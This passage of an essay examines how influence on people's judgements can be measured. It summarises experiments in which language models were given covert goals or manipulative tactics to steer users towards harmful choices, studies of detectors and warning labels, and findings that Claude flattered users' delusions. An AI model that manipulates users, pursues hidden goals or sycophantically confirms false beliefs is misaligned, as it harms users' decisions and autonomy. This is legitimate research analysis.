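The surgeon's choice of words makes a good example. Researchers could tell one group of patients that 10% of people die in the operation, tell a second group that 90% survive, and tell a third group that 90% survive while explaining that this wording tends to make people choose surgery. Suppose that 60% of the first group, 75% of the second and 72% of the third choose the operation. The share of the effect that survives disclosure is:

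surviving share = (72 − 60) ÷ (75 − 60) = 0.8

Knowing about an influence does not always remove its effect, just as two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them. Patients may therefore mind the wording and still be affected by it. Researchers can check by asking the third group whether they want the wording to affect their decision. If most say no but still choose surgery at the higher rate, the wording is still affecting the group's choices without their approval.

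Dark patterns, which are deceptive interface designs, need a different comparison. Suppose a website hides its "cancel" button behind six screens of warnings. Telling customers about this does not remove the screens, so a customer who still fails to cancel may have run out of patience. Researchers have to disclose the pattern and then offer a one-click choice. If many customers then cancel, their earlier subscriptions were poor evidence of what they wanted.

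For a false message, disclosure means a retraction. The right comparison is between people who saw the message and its retraction and people who saw neither. If the first group still thinks worse of the politician whom the message accused, the message is influencing them despite the retraction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. The design raises an ethical problem, because researchers have to mislead people and might not be able to undo the effect they are looking for.

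A disclosure can also change what people choose by irritating them. "The shop put the fruit at eye level to steer you" sounds like an accusation, and some customers will put the fruit back out of annoyance. A placebo would help, as with Castro in the Russian lists. Researchers could tell another group, in the same suspicious tone, about something that doesn't affect what people buy, such as the colour of the storeroom door. If those customers also put the fruit back, the tone causes at least part of the reaction.

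### The comparison condition is also an influence

Each of these methods compares a judgement with one made under a condition the researcher chose, and that condition influences people too. The surgeon's patients have to hear some figure first. A researcher who treats the 10% death rate as neutral will conclude that the 90% survival rate makes patients too willing, while one who treats the survival rate as neutral will conclude from the same data that the death rate makes them too fearful. The data show only that the wording affects patients' judgements.

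The other methods involve similar choices. Someone writes the briefing material for a deliberative poll and decides which experts count as balanced. Someone decides that knowing who holds which office makes a voter informed. If people who leave social media in a removal trial spend that time watching one television channel, the trial compares the platform with the channel.

Researchers can reduce the problem by making several comparisons and reporting all of them. Frye and colleagues compared their two kinds of list and found that the choice between them could change the estimate of Putin's support by 8 points. Varying a minor detail is less useful. The two equations for the British referendum agree to within a point, but both rely on the same six quiz questions, so their agreement doesn't show whether a different quiz would have given a different result. For deliberative polls, organisers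 can ask people on each side of the dispute to approve the briefing material, which protects against an organiser's bias but not against an assumption that both sides share.

Comparisons are hardest to find for influences that begin in childhood. The woman in the trained country would probably give the same answer anonymously, after a weekend of discussion, or a month after the broadcaster went off the air. Researchers cannot randomly assign children to different upbringings, but governments sometimes create a rough substitute. If one province had adopted the ruler's curriculum ten years later than its neighbours, researchers could compare people who went to school there during those years with people of the same age in the neighbouring provinces. But the people who escaped the curriculum were also influenced by their teachers, so the comparison would measure the difference between two upbringings.

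## Measuring how AI systems influence people's judgements

A conversation with a chatbot is much easier to study than an upbringing, because researchers can randomly assign people to talk to the chatbot, record every word, and ask them what they think before and after. Researchers can also give the same system two sets of instructions and compare the results.

### Manipulative methods and changed minds

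In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied conversations with the company's language model Gemini 3 Pro. The 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. They rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the topic. They could then act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

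About a third of the participants learned about the topic from cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with the model, which had a covert goal of winning them over to one side. For about half of these people, the researchers told the model to use certain manipulative cues. For the rest, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

The cues fell into eight categories, including appeals to fear or guilt, disparaging other people, and making people doubt their own perceptions. A language model checked the public policy conversations and found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to use them, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only the covert goal. The researchers call this frequency Gemini's propensity to manipulate, and distinguish it from efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs and actions change.

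Using cues more than three times as often did not consistently bring more success:

| Topic | The model compared with the cards | Cue instructions compared with the covert goal alone |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed more beliefs and won more signatures | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both versions changed more beliefs and got more people to invest their bonus | Strengthened more beliefs, but reversed no more of them and attracted no more investors |
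| Health | With cue instructions it reversed more beliefs; with the covert goal alone it strengthened fewer | Reversed more beliefs |

People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged others. These correlations don't show which cues change people's minds, since the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

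If manipulation is a kind of method, as Klenk and most other philosophers think, then the model manipulated people far more often when it had cue instructions. If manipulation is judged only by its effects, the model was about equally manipulative on public policy with and without those instructions. Neither measure is enough by itself, because counting cues would miss the official's one-sided briefing, which contains none, and counting changed minds includes people who heard a good argument. The EU's AI Act requires both a manipulative technique and a distorted decision.

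Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive" efficacy for this reason. To find out how much of the change came from manipulation, they would have needed another group that talked to a model openly arguing for the same side without using the cues.

Results also depend on the control group. In the health study, the cards appeared to be reviews from focus groups and were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the model did badly there. Results in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a developer cannot sum up a model's ability to manipulate people in one number.

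### Assistants with a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants discussed the decisions with a neutral assistant that tried to help them, one with a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option, or one with the same kind of goal and a set of psychological tactics.

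| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial decisions** | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Found the assistant helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Emotional decisions** | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Found the assistant helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
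| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures, but the gap is large with either set of figures. Adding tactics did not increase harmful choices. In the financial decisions, it moved people's ratings of the options somewhat further towards the hidden goal but also made more people suspicious.

The gap between the groups overstates the harm, because the neutral assistant gave good advice. In the financial decisions, it led 31.7% of people to switch to the best option, compared with about 5% for the other two assistants. Someone who chose badly after talking to a manipulative assistant might have chosen just as badly with no assistant.

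If tactics add so little, software that detects them should be poor at predicting whose mind will change. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this with 1,035 people who asked an assistant for everyday advice. Some versions of the assistant had a hidden incentive, either harmful or benign. The researchers ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or unethical persuasion on the transcripts. These methods produced nine scores, but only an overall rating of persuasiveness was related to how far people's beliefs moved, with a correlation of just 0.14.

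Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict each person's new rating from the conversation and the old rating. The predicted and actual changes in rating had correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, so the best model accounted for about a fifth of the variation. Some of this success may come from the old rating alone, because very high and very low ratings tend to drift back towards the middle. But some of the change was probably the ordinary inconsistency of people answering twice, which no detector could predict.

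Both results suggest that a company cannot show that a chatbot is harmless by scanning its messages for suspicious wording. The scan may still be worth doing, because an attempt to manipulate someone can be wrong even if it fails, but harm has to be measured separately.

Another test is to reveal the hidden goal during the conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden goal. After its third reply, 238 of them saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative, and from then on they could see labels on its messages that named the tactic and the goal behind it. People without the labels moved 15.3 points towards the assistant's goal on a 100-point scale, and people with them moved 3.3. The share of the effect that survived disclosure was therefore:

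surviving share = 3.3 ÷ 15.3 = 0.22

We would expect this if the influence depended on staying hidden, as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum say manipulation does. But the calculation assumes that people would not have moved without the influence, and the experiment had no honest assistant for comparison. A warning might also make people reject good advice, so a placebo would help here too, such as the same warning on an assistant with no hidden goal.

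Such labels would be hard to provide outside a laboratory. Smith and colleagues took theirs from the assistant's plan for each reply. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between a language model's labels and theirs was at most 0.11. If trained readers disagree about which replies are manipulative, a count of manipulative replies depends heavily on who labels them.

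### Real conversations

Experiments show what a model can do when someone gives it a hidden goal, but most people use chatbots that haven't been given one. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Language models rated the conversations and summarised them in groups, so the researchers did not have to read anyone's messages.

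They looked for signs that a conversation could distort a person's:

- beliefs about reality, for example by confirming a delusion;
- value judgements, when the person hands over moral questions to the assistant; or
- actions, when the person lets the assistant make decisions or write messages that depend on personal values.

They rated each kind as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgements, occasionally asking for the assistant's opinion is mild, treating the assistant as the arbiter of right and wrong is moderate, and systematically relying on it for moral judgements is severe.

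These ratings mostly measure the potential for distortion. Sharma and colleagues compare the assistant to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what she knows about her illness. Whether this harms her depends on whether the doctor acts as she would want. To judge whether a chatbot acts as its user would want, an investigator would need to know the user's values, which are rarely clear from a transcript.

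Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,140 of the 1.5 million, making it the most common severe kind. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Software made up about 40% of all use, so the overall rate would rise if programmers stopped using Claude, even if Claude treated everyone else as before.

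When the researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because it counts "severe" as agreeing with "moderate". Because severe cases are rare, even small error rates matter. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076% rated severe. The study probably also missed some severe cases, because an initial filter discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are not precise estimates.

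Their summaries show a different kind of influence than the experiments do. When people's grasp of reality was at risk, the assistant had most often flattered them by agreeing with what they already believed, and had rarely made anything up. Typically, a user asked for confirmation, received it, and built a larger claim on it. Most definitions of manipulation do not fit this well, because the assistant was not steering anyone towards a goal of its own. Klenk's definition fits better if training made the assistant agreeable regardless of whether the user had good reasons for the belief. Measuring how far people move from their initial preferences would also miss much of the problem, because these users became more certain of what they already thought.

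Sharma and colleagues also looked for actual distortion. They found signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. For example, some users sent a message that Claude had written and later came back to say it "wasn't me". The researchers detected no actual distortion of value judgements.

That last result is almost uninformative because the method detects a distorted value judgement only if the user recognises it and mentions it in the same conversation. Someone whose values a chatbot had thoroughly changed would see nothing to regret, so the count would be zero whether chatbots never changed users' values or always changed them thoroughly.

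### What users' approval reveals

Claude users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average for conversations in which people had visibly adopted a false belief.

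Approval was below average where people's actions or value judgements had actually been at odds with their values. (Unlike the main sample, this one contained some distorted value judgements.) This offers limited reassurance, because the researchers identified these cases partly by expressions of regret, and people who say they regret following advice will tend to give it a thumbs down.

The ratings are also limited because few users leave them, they apply to a whole conversation, and they do not show whether the user would have preferred a more independent-minded answer. Someone in distress may be grateful for any patient reply. Even so, the results show that high approval is not evidence that a chatbot leaves people's judgement intact.

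Developers use people's ratings to train chatbots, so Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that guides training by predicting which answers people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select among them. Selecting from more answers barely changed the share that took over the user's judgement. The preference model had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but this was not enough to protect people's autonomy.

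Sabour's experiment allows a rough estimate of how much approval reveals. Suppose that half of all financial assistants are neutral and half have a hidden goal. If a user finds an assistant helpful, the chance that it has a hidden goal is:

86.8 ÷ (86.8 + 97.5) = 0.47

If a user finds the assistant helpful, the chance that it is manipulative falls only from 50% to 47%. If the user does not find it helpful, the chance rises to 13.2 ÷ (13.2 + 2.5) = 84%. This second figure is very uncertain, because each group had only about 40 people and just one person was dissatisfied with the neutral assistant. Still, disapproval seems to be more informative than approval, just as a low score is more informative than a high one on questionnaires about autonomy.

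Sabour and colleagues describe the helpfulness ratings as comparable and take this as a sign that people were largely unaware of the manipulation. This description fits the emotional decisions, at least for the assistant without tactics. But in the financial decisions the ratings fell by 11 to 19 points, so manipulation did lower people's approval, though far too little to protect them.

People can also like an assistant while knowing that it is trying to persuade them, as they can with a friend. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice an attempt to change their moral judgements, because participants found the persuasive chatbot and a neutral one equally likable and convincing. Asking participants afterwards what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would be a better test of whether they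 noticed.

### Persuasion by many facts

Influence is hardest to classify when it works mainly by telling people things. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In a typical condition, they moved people's agreement 9.4 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation.

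The researchers tried eight persuasion strategies, including telling stories and appealing to moral values. Giving facts and evidence worked best, shifting people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added only about 0.4 points in total.

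In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an election. The conversations changed people's preferences more than political video advertisements usually do. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, and facts about policy persuaded them more than arguments about the candidates' personalities.

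AI systems can influence people's judgements without techniques unique to machines. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) finds that the number of factual claims accounts for much of models' advantage over expert human persuaders. People who made more claims were also more persuasive than people who made fewer, but a model can produce claims faster.

Under the reasons test for legitimate value change, whether this persuasion threatens people's autonomy depends on whether they would still have changed their minds if there had been no good reasons to. It looks like rational persuasion because Lin's participants knew what the model was doing, and a scan for manipulative cues would probably find little in a list of statistics, but neither point shows how they would have responded without good reasons.

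In Hackenburg's experiments, fact-checking software rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was accurate 78% of the time under other instructions, but only 62% when told to give facts and evidence. After accounting for the total number of claims, inaccurate claims did not seem more persuasive than accurate ones. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, who worked on the experiments, says that lies are not more compelling than the truth. The results also give little sign that accuracy makes a claim more persuasive, at least in a short conversation.

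People who rely on a false claim are not necessarily reasoning badly. A juror may reason well from a forged document, and the fault then lies with the forger. But if a false claim would have persuaded the juror as well as a true one, the verdict does not depend on what really happened. In such a case, an investigator should report that the source was unreliable, without implying that the person was gullible.

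The control test raises a further doubt. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive methods, the model made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. In a nine-minute conversation, someone would hear a new claim about every 25 seconds. They could question any claim and leave at any time, but they could not check every claim before hearing the next.

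Accurate claims would solve only part of the problem. Rand also points out, in a report by AIhub, that an argument can mislead by omission even if everything in it is true. A model assigned a side to argue, like the official who wants a new road, will leave out the unfavourable studies whether or not that side is right.

Persuasion by facts therefore seems legitimate when the claims are accurate, the person knows they are hearing one side, and the other side is as easy to hear. A court roughly meets these conditions, so people don't generally accuse a barrister of manipulating the jury just by arguing well. A chatbot that volunteers a one-sided case to someone who asked for neutral advice does not meet them, even if its facts are accurate. Researchers could test how much the merits of each case matter by having a second model present the opposite case with an equal number of claims. If people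 ended up agreeing with whichever model spoke last, the evidence would explain little of the change in their views.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) compares how language models change people's views on political questions with how views changed in deliberative polls on the same questions, which it treats as the standard. Shen and colleagues argue that participants in these polls change their minds mainly because they recognise reasons they endorse, so a model whose influence is very different from the polls' deserves suspicion. They report that the models' influence went in the same direction as the polls'.

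Comparing a model's effect on people's views with the results of deliberative polls is a useful check for bias, because a model that always pushed people to the left or the right would fail it. The comparison is less useful for detecting manipulation, because a model could lead people to the views they would have reached in a deliberative poll by giving them more claims than they had time to check. It also shares the polls' own problems, such as the influence of whoever chose the briefing material.

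Hackenburg's results show how a developer could cause illegitimate influence without intending to. The researchers trained a program to predict which reply would be most persuasive, and used it to choose among a model's draft replies. With ordinary open models, this moved people a further 2.3 points, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points even though nobody had asked for falsehoods.

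### Effects over months and across populations

Some of these changes last. In Hackenburg's follow-up a month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. This is more than one would expect if people had only been polite to the chatbot, but it means that ratings taken straight after a conversation show more than twice the effect that remains a month later.

Teng and colleagues found no such fading after two weeks. People who began with a lenient view of someone's bad behaviour rated it 3.2 on average on a nine-point scale, then 4.4 after the conversation and 4.7 two weeks later. Those who began with a strict view went from 7.5 to 7.1 and then 7.0. But only 53 people took part, 47 of whom returned for the follow-up. The chatbot also argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below, so it always pushed people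 towards the middle, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The researchers report extra analyses that rule out this drift as an explanation. Assigning the direction at random would have ruled it out more convincingly, and shown whether the chatbot could make people with the same starting view either stricter or more lenient.

Repeated use may change people's relationship with a chatbot, as well as their opinions. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot over several sessions. With every version of the chatbot, people came to see it as more competent and useful, felt closer to it, and told it more about themselves. The study does not show whether closeness led people to disclose more or the other way round. People who grow more trusting with each session might be easier to influence in the tenth conversation than in the first. An experiment with only one conversation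 would not detect this.

Conversations can also change whom people want to talk to. Experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time, even if they had not chosen the AI at first. They made this choice straight after the conversation, so the experiments do not show how long the preference lasts. Like Maya, who came to love opera, these people may have discovered something they value. But a preference for an AI listener could also reinforce itself if it leaves people with fewer friends to compare the AI with.

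Effects on a whole population are much less certain. Hackenburg's participants were paid, and the researchers doubt that many people would voluntarily have long political arguments with a chatbot. If rival campaigns used equally persuasive models, much of their influence would cancel out, but the cancelling might be uneven. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told all the models to be truthful. If one popular assistant gave most of the country the same slant, nothing would cancel out its influence.

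Trends in real use are hard to interpret. In the rated Claude conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, including within the riskiest topics. New models may have contributed, but people may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different kinds of users may have started leaving ratings.

Random assignment does not solve this problem. Surveys cited in *Tailored to you* found that about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults use AI every day, so many people in any control group have been talking to chatbots for months. An experiment measures only the effect of one more conversation. If chatbots had already moved everyone's opinion by 5 points over the past year, and one more conversation moved it another 2, the experiment would measure only the 2-point effect.

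## Reporting autonomy alongside wellbeing

Even if researchers overcame these problems and could check whether a person's judgement of her own life was really her own, they would still have to decide what to do with the results. Suppose people in Population A rate their lives at 7.5 out of 10 on average, and 40% of them pass the check. In Population B, the average is 6.8 and 90% pass. Which population ranks higher depends on how researchers use the two figures, and each way of using them fits a different view of how autonomy and wellbeing are related.

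| Method | View of autonomy behind it | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the ratings that pass | Wellbeing requires it | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Weight and add (equal weights) | It is one part of wellbeing | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Report side by side | It is a separate good | 7.5 and 40% | 6.8 and 90% |
| Maximise wellbeing within limits on influence | Others must not take it away | Depends on its past | Depends on its past |

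### Counting only the ratings that pass

Anyone who agrees with Sumner that inauthentic happiness is not wellbeing has a reason to count only the ratings that pass. The quickest way is to multiply the average rating by the pass rate, which gives 7.5 × 0.4 = 3.0 for A and 6.8 × 0.9 = 6.1 for B. This counts everyone who fails as a zero and assumes that people who pass are as satisfied on average as everyone else.

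The assumption matters less than the choice to score everyone who fails as zero. In A, the people who pass could average anything from 3.75 to 10 without changing the overall average of 7.5. If researchers enter zeros for everyone else, A's score lies between 1.5 and 4.0 and B's between 5.8 and 6.8, so B is always ahead. If they leave those entries blank, A's score lies between 3.75 and 10 and B's between 6.4 and 7.6, so either could be ahead.

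Scoring people who fail the autonomy test as zero is hard to defend, because it gives a contented woman whose teachers shaped her standards the same score as someone whose life is unbearable. It can also give very different populations the same score. A third population with an average of 4 and a pass rate of 75% would score 3.0, just like A, although its people are mostly autonomous and miserable.

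The result also depends on the pass mark. The OECD warns that thresholds can create artificial "data cliffs", where a small difference near the cut-off looks like a large one. If a fifth of the people in A narrowly fail, a slightly lower pass mark would raise A's pass rate to 60% and its score from 3.0 to 4.5, even though nobody's life or judgement had changed.

### Adding the scores

If autonomy is one part of wellbeing, researchers can put both figures on a scale from 0 to 1 and add them, with a weight w for satisfaction:

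index = w × (satisfaction ÷ 10) + (1 − w) × pass rate

A leads by 0.07 on satisfaction, and B leads by 0.50 on autonomy. A therefore comes first only if w, the weight on satisfaction, is greater than 0.50 ÷ 0.57, or about 88%.

This figure depends on how satisfaction is scaled. National averages in the 2026 happiness ranking run from 1.4 in Afghanistan to 7.8 in Finland, so a researcher might reasonably set the lowest at 0 and the highest at 1. A's lead on satisfaction then grows to 0.11, and satisfaction needs only about 82% of the weight for A to come first.

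The World Happiness Report rejects indexes of this kind because their variables and weights reflect the interests of the teams that prepare them. With equal weights on the original scale, a government could also offset a one-point fall in average satisfaction by getting another 10% of people to pass the check, and the total wouldn't show the fall. Researchers who don't want to choose a weight can publish the break-even weight, here 88% for satisfaction, and let readers decide whether satisfaction should get more.

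### Publishing both figures

Reporting autonomy alongside wellbeing suits people who think autonomy is a separate good, but people who disagree can use it too. It also preserves information, because neither figure can replace the other. In Chad, for example, felt autonomy and life satisfaction were barely related.

Researchers should publish separate satisfaction ratings for people who pass and people who fail, because two overall averages do not show which people are satisfied. Suppose that in A the people who pass average 6.0 and those who fail average 8.5, while in B the figures are 6.9 and 5.9. In A, whatever undermines people's autonomy may also be making them content, as the schools do in the trained country. In B, the people who fail are less content than those who pass, as one would expect if many of them live with controlling relatives. Separate ratings would not, however, establish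 what causes the difference between the groups.

Reporting autonomy alongside wellbeing has the drawback that it doesn't rank one population above the other, and a finance ministry with money for one programme has to choose. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, write that governments use lists of factors to find ways of improving lives, but use life evaluations to settle the trade-offs between competing proposals. If officials in A did this, they would publish the autonomy figure but ignore it when choosing between programmes.

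### Setting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran propose that an AI system should try to raise its estimate of a person's wellbeing, but only within set limits on how it changes her. The limits rule out some options but add nothing to the score. A government could adopt the same rule if it thought of autonomy as something it must not take from people, rather than something to maximize.

Suppose a population starts with an average wellbeing of 6.6 and a pass rate of 90%. Building clinics would turn it into B, and teaching children that it is greedy to want more would turn it into A. If no policy may lower the pass rate by more than 10 points, a government choosing between the two has to build the clinics. But if A's schools have already taught this lesson for fifty years, the rule doesn't require anyone to reform them, because leaving them alone doesn't lower the pass rate. Like the bounded-influence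 constraint, the rule depends on the baseline.

A government that wants the highest average will also tend to use all the influence it is allowed, if influence is cheaper than clinics. If it is allowed another 10 points every year, it could lower the pass rate from 90% to 40% in five years. Kanwal and Tran also suggest limiting the conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values. That would not help the woman in the trained country, because everything she wants already fits her values.

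Limits are therefore better for deciding what a government or company may do next, while side-by-side figures are better for describing how people are now, so neither can replace the other.

### What official statistics record

Official statisticians mostly report separate measures side by side, but they do not yet report whether people's preferences and judgements are free from manipulation. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends that household surveys ask three questions, which take about a minute: how satisfied people are with their lives, how worthwhile they find what they do, and how much pain they have felt in the past week. Autonomy appears only in a longer, lower-priority set, where people rate from 0 to 10 how far they agree that "I am able to do things that I really want and value in life".

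The OECD (2025) took this statement from work by Richard Ryan, one of the founders of self-determination theory, and his colleague Frank Martela. Finland's government used it in a regular survey from 2022 to 2024. The statement would detect the constraint on a woman who wants to work but whose husband will not let her. But the woman in the trained country would give it a 10, because she can do everything her teachers taught her to want. The longer set also includes an item on whether life has been a process of learning, changing and growth, and Simon, who never came home from his religious retreat, would presumably agree with it.

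The OECD's guidelines advise against asking about life satisfaction straight after questions on income, political beliefs or discrimination, which might change how people answer. But they offer no way to detect the influence of twenty years of schooling, because the OECD defines subjective wellbeing as a set of mental states, and this definition doesn't cover how a person came to be in them. Evidence about how those states arose might fit better in the OECD's wider framework, which sets subjective wellbeing beside measures such as health, knowledge and income.

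The World Happiness Report uses the Gallup World Poll's freedom question to help explain differences between countries, but not to filter or weight its ranking. In Helliwell and colleagues' equation, a country scores about 0.15 points higher on the ladder if 10 percentage points more of its people are satisfied with their freedom, other things being equal. The difference falls to 0.07 when the equation also includes people's emotions, so positive emotions may explain much of the link.

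The same people report their freedom and rate their lives, so a cheerful person might give high answers to both questions. To test for this, Helliwell and colleagues randomly split each country's respondents in half and used one half's answers about freedom and other social conditions to explain the other half's life ratings. The estimated effects shrank by less than 6%. This is good evidence that individual temperament does not explain the link between freedom and life ratings, but it cannot rule out an influence on the whole country, such as schooling, because that would affect both halves.

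The freedom question also gives strange results in some countries. According to Gallup's *People Worldwide More Satisfied With Their Freedom in Life* (2026), 48% of Greeks are satisfied with their freedom, compared with over 90% of people in Cambodia, Vietnam, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, where Freedom House finds very little political freedom. Between 2006 and 2025, satisfaction with freedom in the median country rose from 71% to 82%, while Freedom House recorded a steady decline in freedom worldwide.

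Gallup suggests that its question concerns day-to-day freedom rather than political rights, and that some people may feel pressure to say they are satisfied. People who struggle on their incomes also feel less free. In some countries, people may have learned to want less freedom, but the survey data can't distinguish this from the other explanations. Still, the question does seem to reflect some real changes, since satisfaction rose most in the Balkans and other formerly communist parts of Europe and the Caucasus, where many people remember much tighter restrictions.

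National dashboards include more measures but leave the same gap. The UK's Office for National Statistics tracks 60 measures of national wellbeing. Its seven headline measures are life satisfaction, trust in others, self-reported health, young people outside work and education, economic output per head, trust in government, and greenhouse gas emissions. None of these covers how people formed their judgements. Trust in government would be close to perfect in the trained country, so adding it to life satisfaction would make the country look even better.

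### People whose answers would not count

Discounting ratings that fail a test for autonomy could exclude the views of people who have already been wronged. Plant quotes a defence of life satisfaction as a "democratic" measure because it lets people assess their lives by what they themselves consider important. Discounting their ratings would deny that opportunity to people who have had little say in other matters.

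Suppose researchers survey 100 people in A. Forty pass the check and rate their lives at 6.0 on average, 55 fail and rate their lives at 9, and the other five fail and rate their lives at 3. Perhaps those five absorbed the same lessons as everyone else but also have untreated arthritis. If researchers leave out everyone who fails, the published average is 6.0 and excludes the five people's complaints, so it would not change if a clinic relieved their pain.

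One reply is to discount only high ratings, since Hawkins gives reasons to trust people more when they say their lives are bad. That would keep the five and give an average of 5.7. But this can never raise the average, and it would reward anyone who deliberately makes people miserable, such as a party that spreads false rumours, because the resulting complaints would count in full.

It is better to leave all the ratings in the average and publish the results of the check separately. This answers the objection to discounting, though some people may still find it insulting to read that most people in their country failed a test of whether their judgements are their own.

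### Dismissing dissent as manipulation

A government could use the same check against its critics. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned about people who claim to know what others' "real" selves want. Rulers who believe that a citizen's real self agrees with them can ignore what he says, and even coerce him, while claiming to set him free.

A less visible way to do this is through statistics. Suppose that in B, 80 of every 100 people rate their lives at 7.5 and the other 20 at 4, which gives the average of 6.8. If officials declare that foreign media manipulated the 20 dissatisfied people and leave them out, the average rises to 7.5, the same as A's, even though nobody's life has improved.

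Researchers can heed Berlin's warning and still question reported judgements. In the same lecture, he rejected defining freedom as the ability to do what one wishes, because a tyrant could then free his subjects by conditioning them to give up their wishes. He saw danger in both overruling people and training them, and a ruler can exploit either. If nobody may question a reported judgement, the ruler of the trained country can cite its score of 7 as proof that his people approve.

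One protection is to apply the same standard to contented and discontented people. A critic who watches only a foreign channel and a supporter who watches only the state broadcaster both rely on a single source that gains from being believed, so this should count against both or neither. Officials would find this rule much less useful for removing critics, but they could still apply it dishonestly. The stronger protection is never to give them verdicts on individuals.

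### Producing the feeling of autonomy

Once people are rewarded for high autonomy scores, someone will try to raise the scores without making anyone more autonomous. Suppose the autonomy check in A is only a questionnaire, and a popular app persuades another 50% of people to say that their choices are their own. A would then have an average satisfaction of 7.5 and a pass rate of 90%. It would beat B whether researchers multiply the two figures (6.8 to 6.1), add them with any weight on satisfaction, or report them side by side. The app would also not have broken any limit on lowering the pass rate.

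An app could do this without lying, for example by asking users to choose between ten colour schemes and congratulating them on thinking for themselves, while still choosing what they read. Software that tries many designs and keeps those that raise the score might find such tricks even if nobody at the company had thought of them.

People are already working on systems designed to raise wellbeing scores. The Wellbeing Research Centre, the Oxford group that publishes the World Happiness Report, includes how best to write algorithms that optimise wellbeing among the research questions in its *Annual Report 26* (2026). Adding felt autonomy to what these systems optimise would discourage them from making people feel pressured, but it would also reward systems that control people without making them feel controlled.

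It helps to use the autonomy score only for testing and never in training, but a company that tests twenty versions and releases the one with the best score has still selected for whatever raises the score. The test is harder to cheat if it also uses evidence that cannot be changed by making users feel good, such as whether users ever change their minds when they see the opposing case for the first time.

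### Auditing the influencers

Independent measurers would make all these abuses harder. A statistics office is unlikely to assess a ruler's schools fairly if the ruler can dismiss its director. The World Happiness Report uses data from a polling company and has independent experts analyse them. This protects the calculations, but respondents may still fear the interviewer or believe what their schools taught them.

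For surveys of minorities, the OECD recommends that the community itself should govern its data and decide on the methods. This is sensible where outsiders have often misjudged a community, but it could make things worse where a few leaders control what members hear, because those leaders might also control the evidence about the community.

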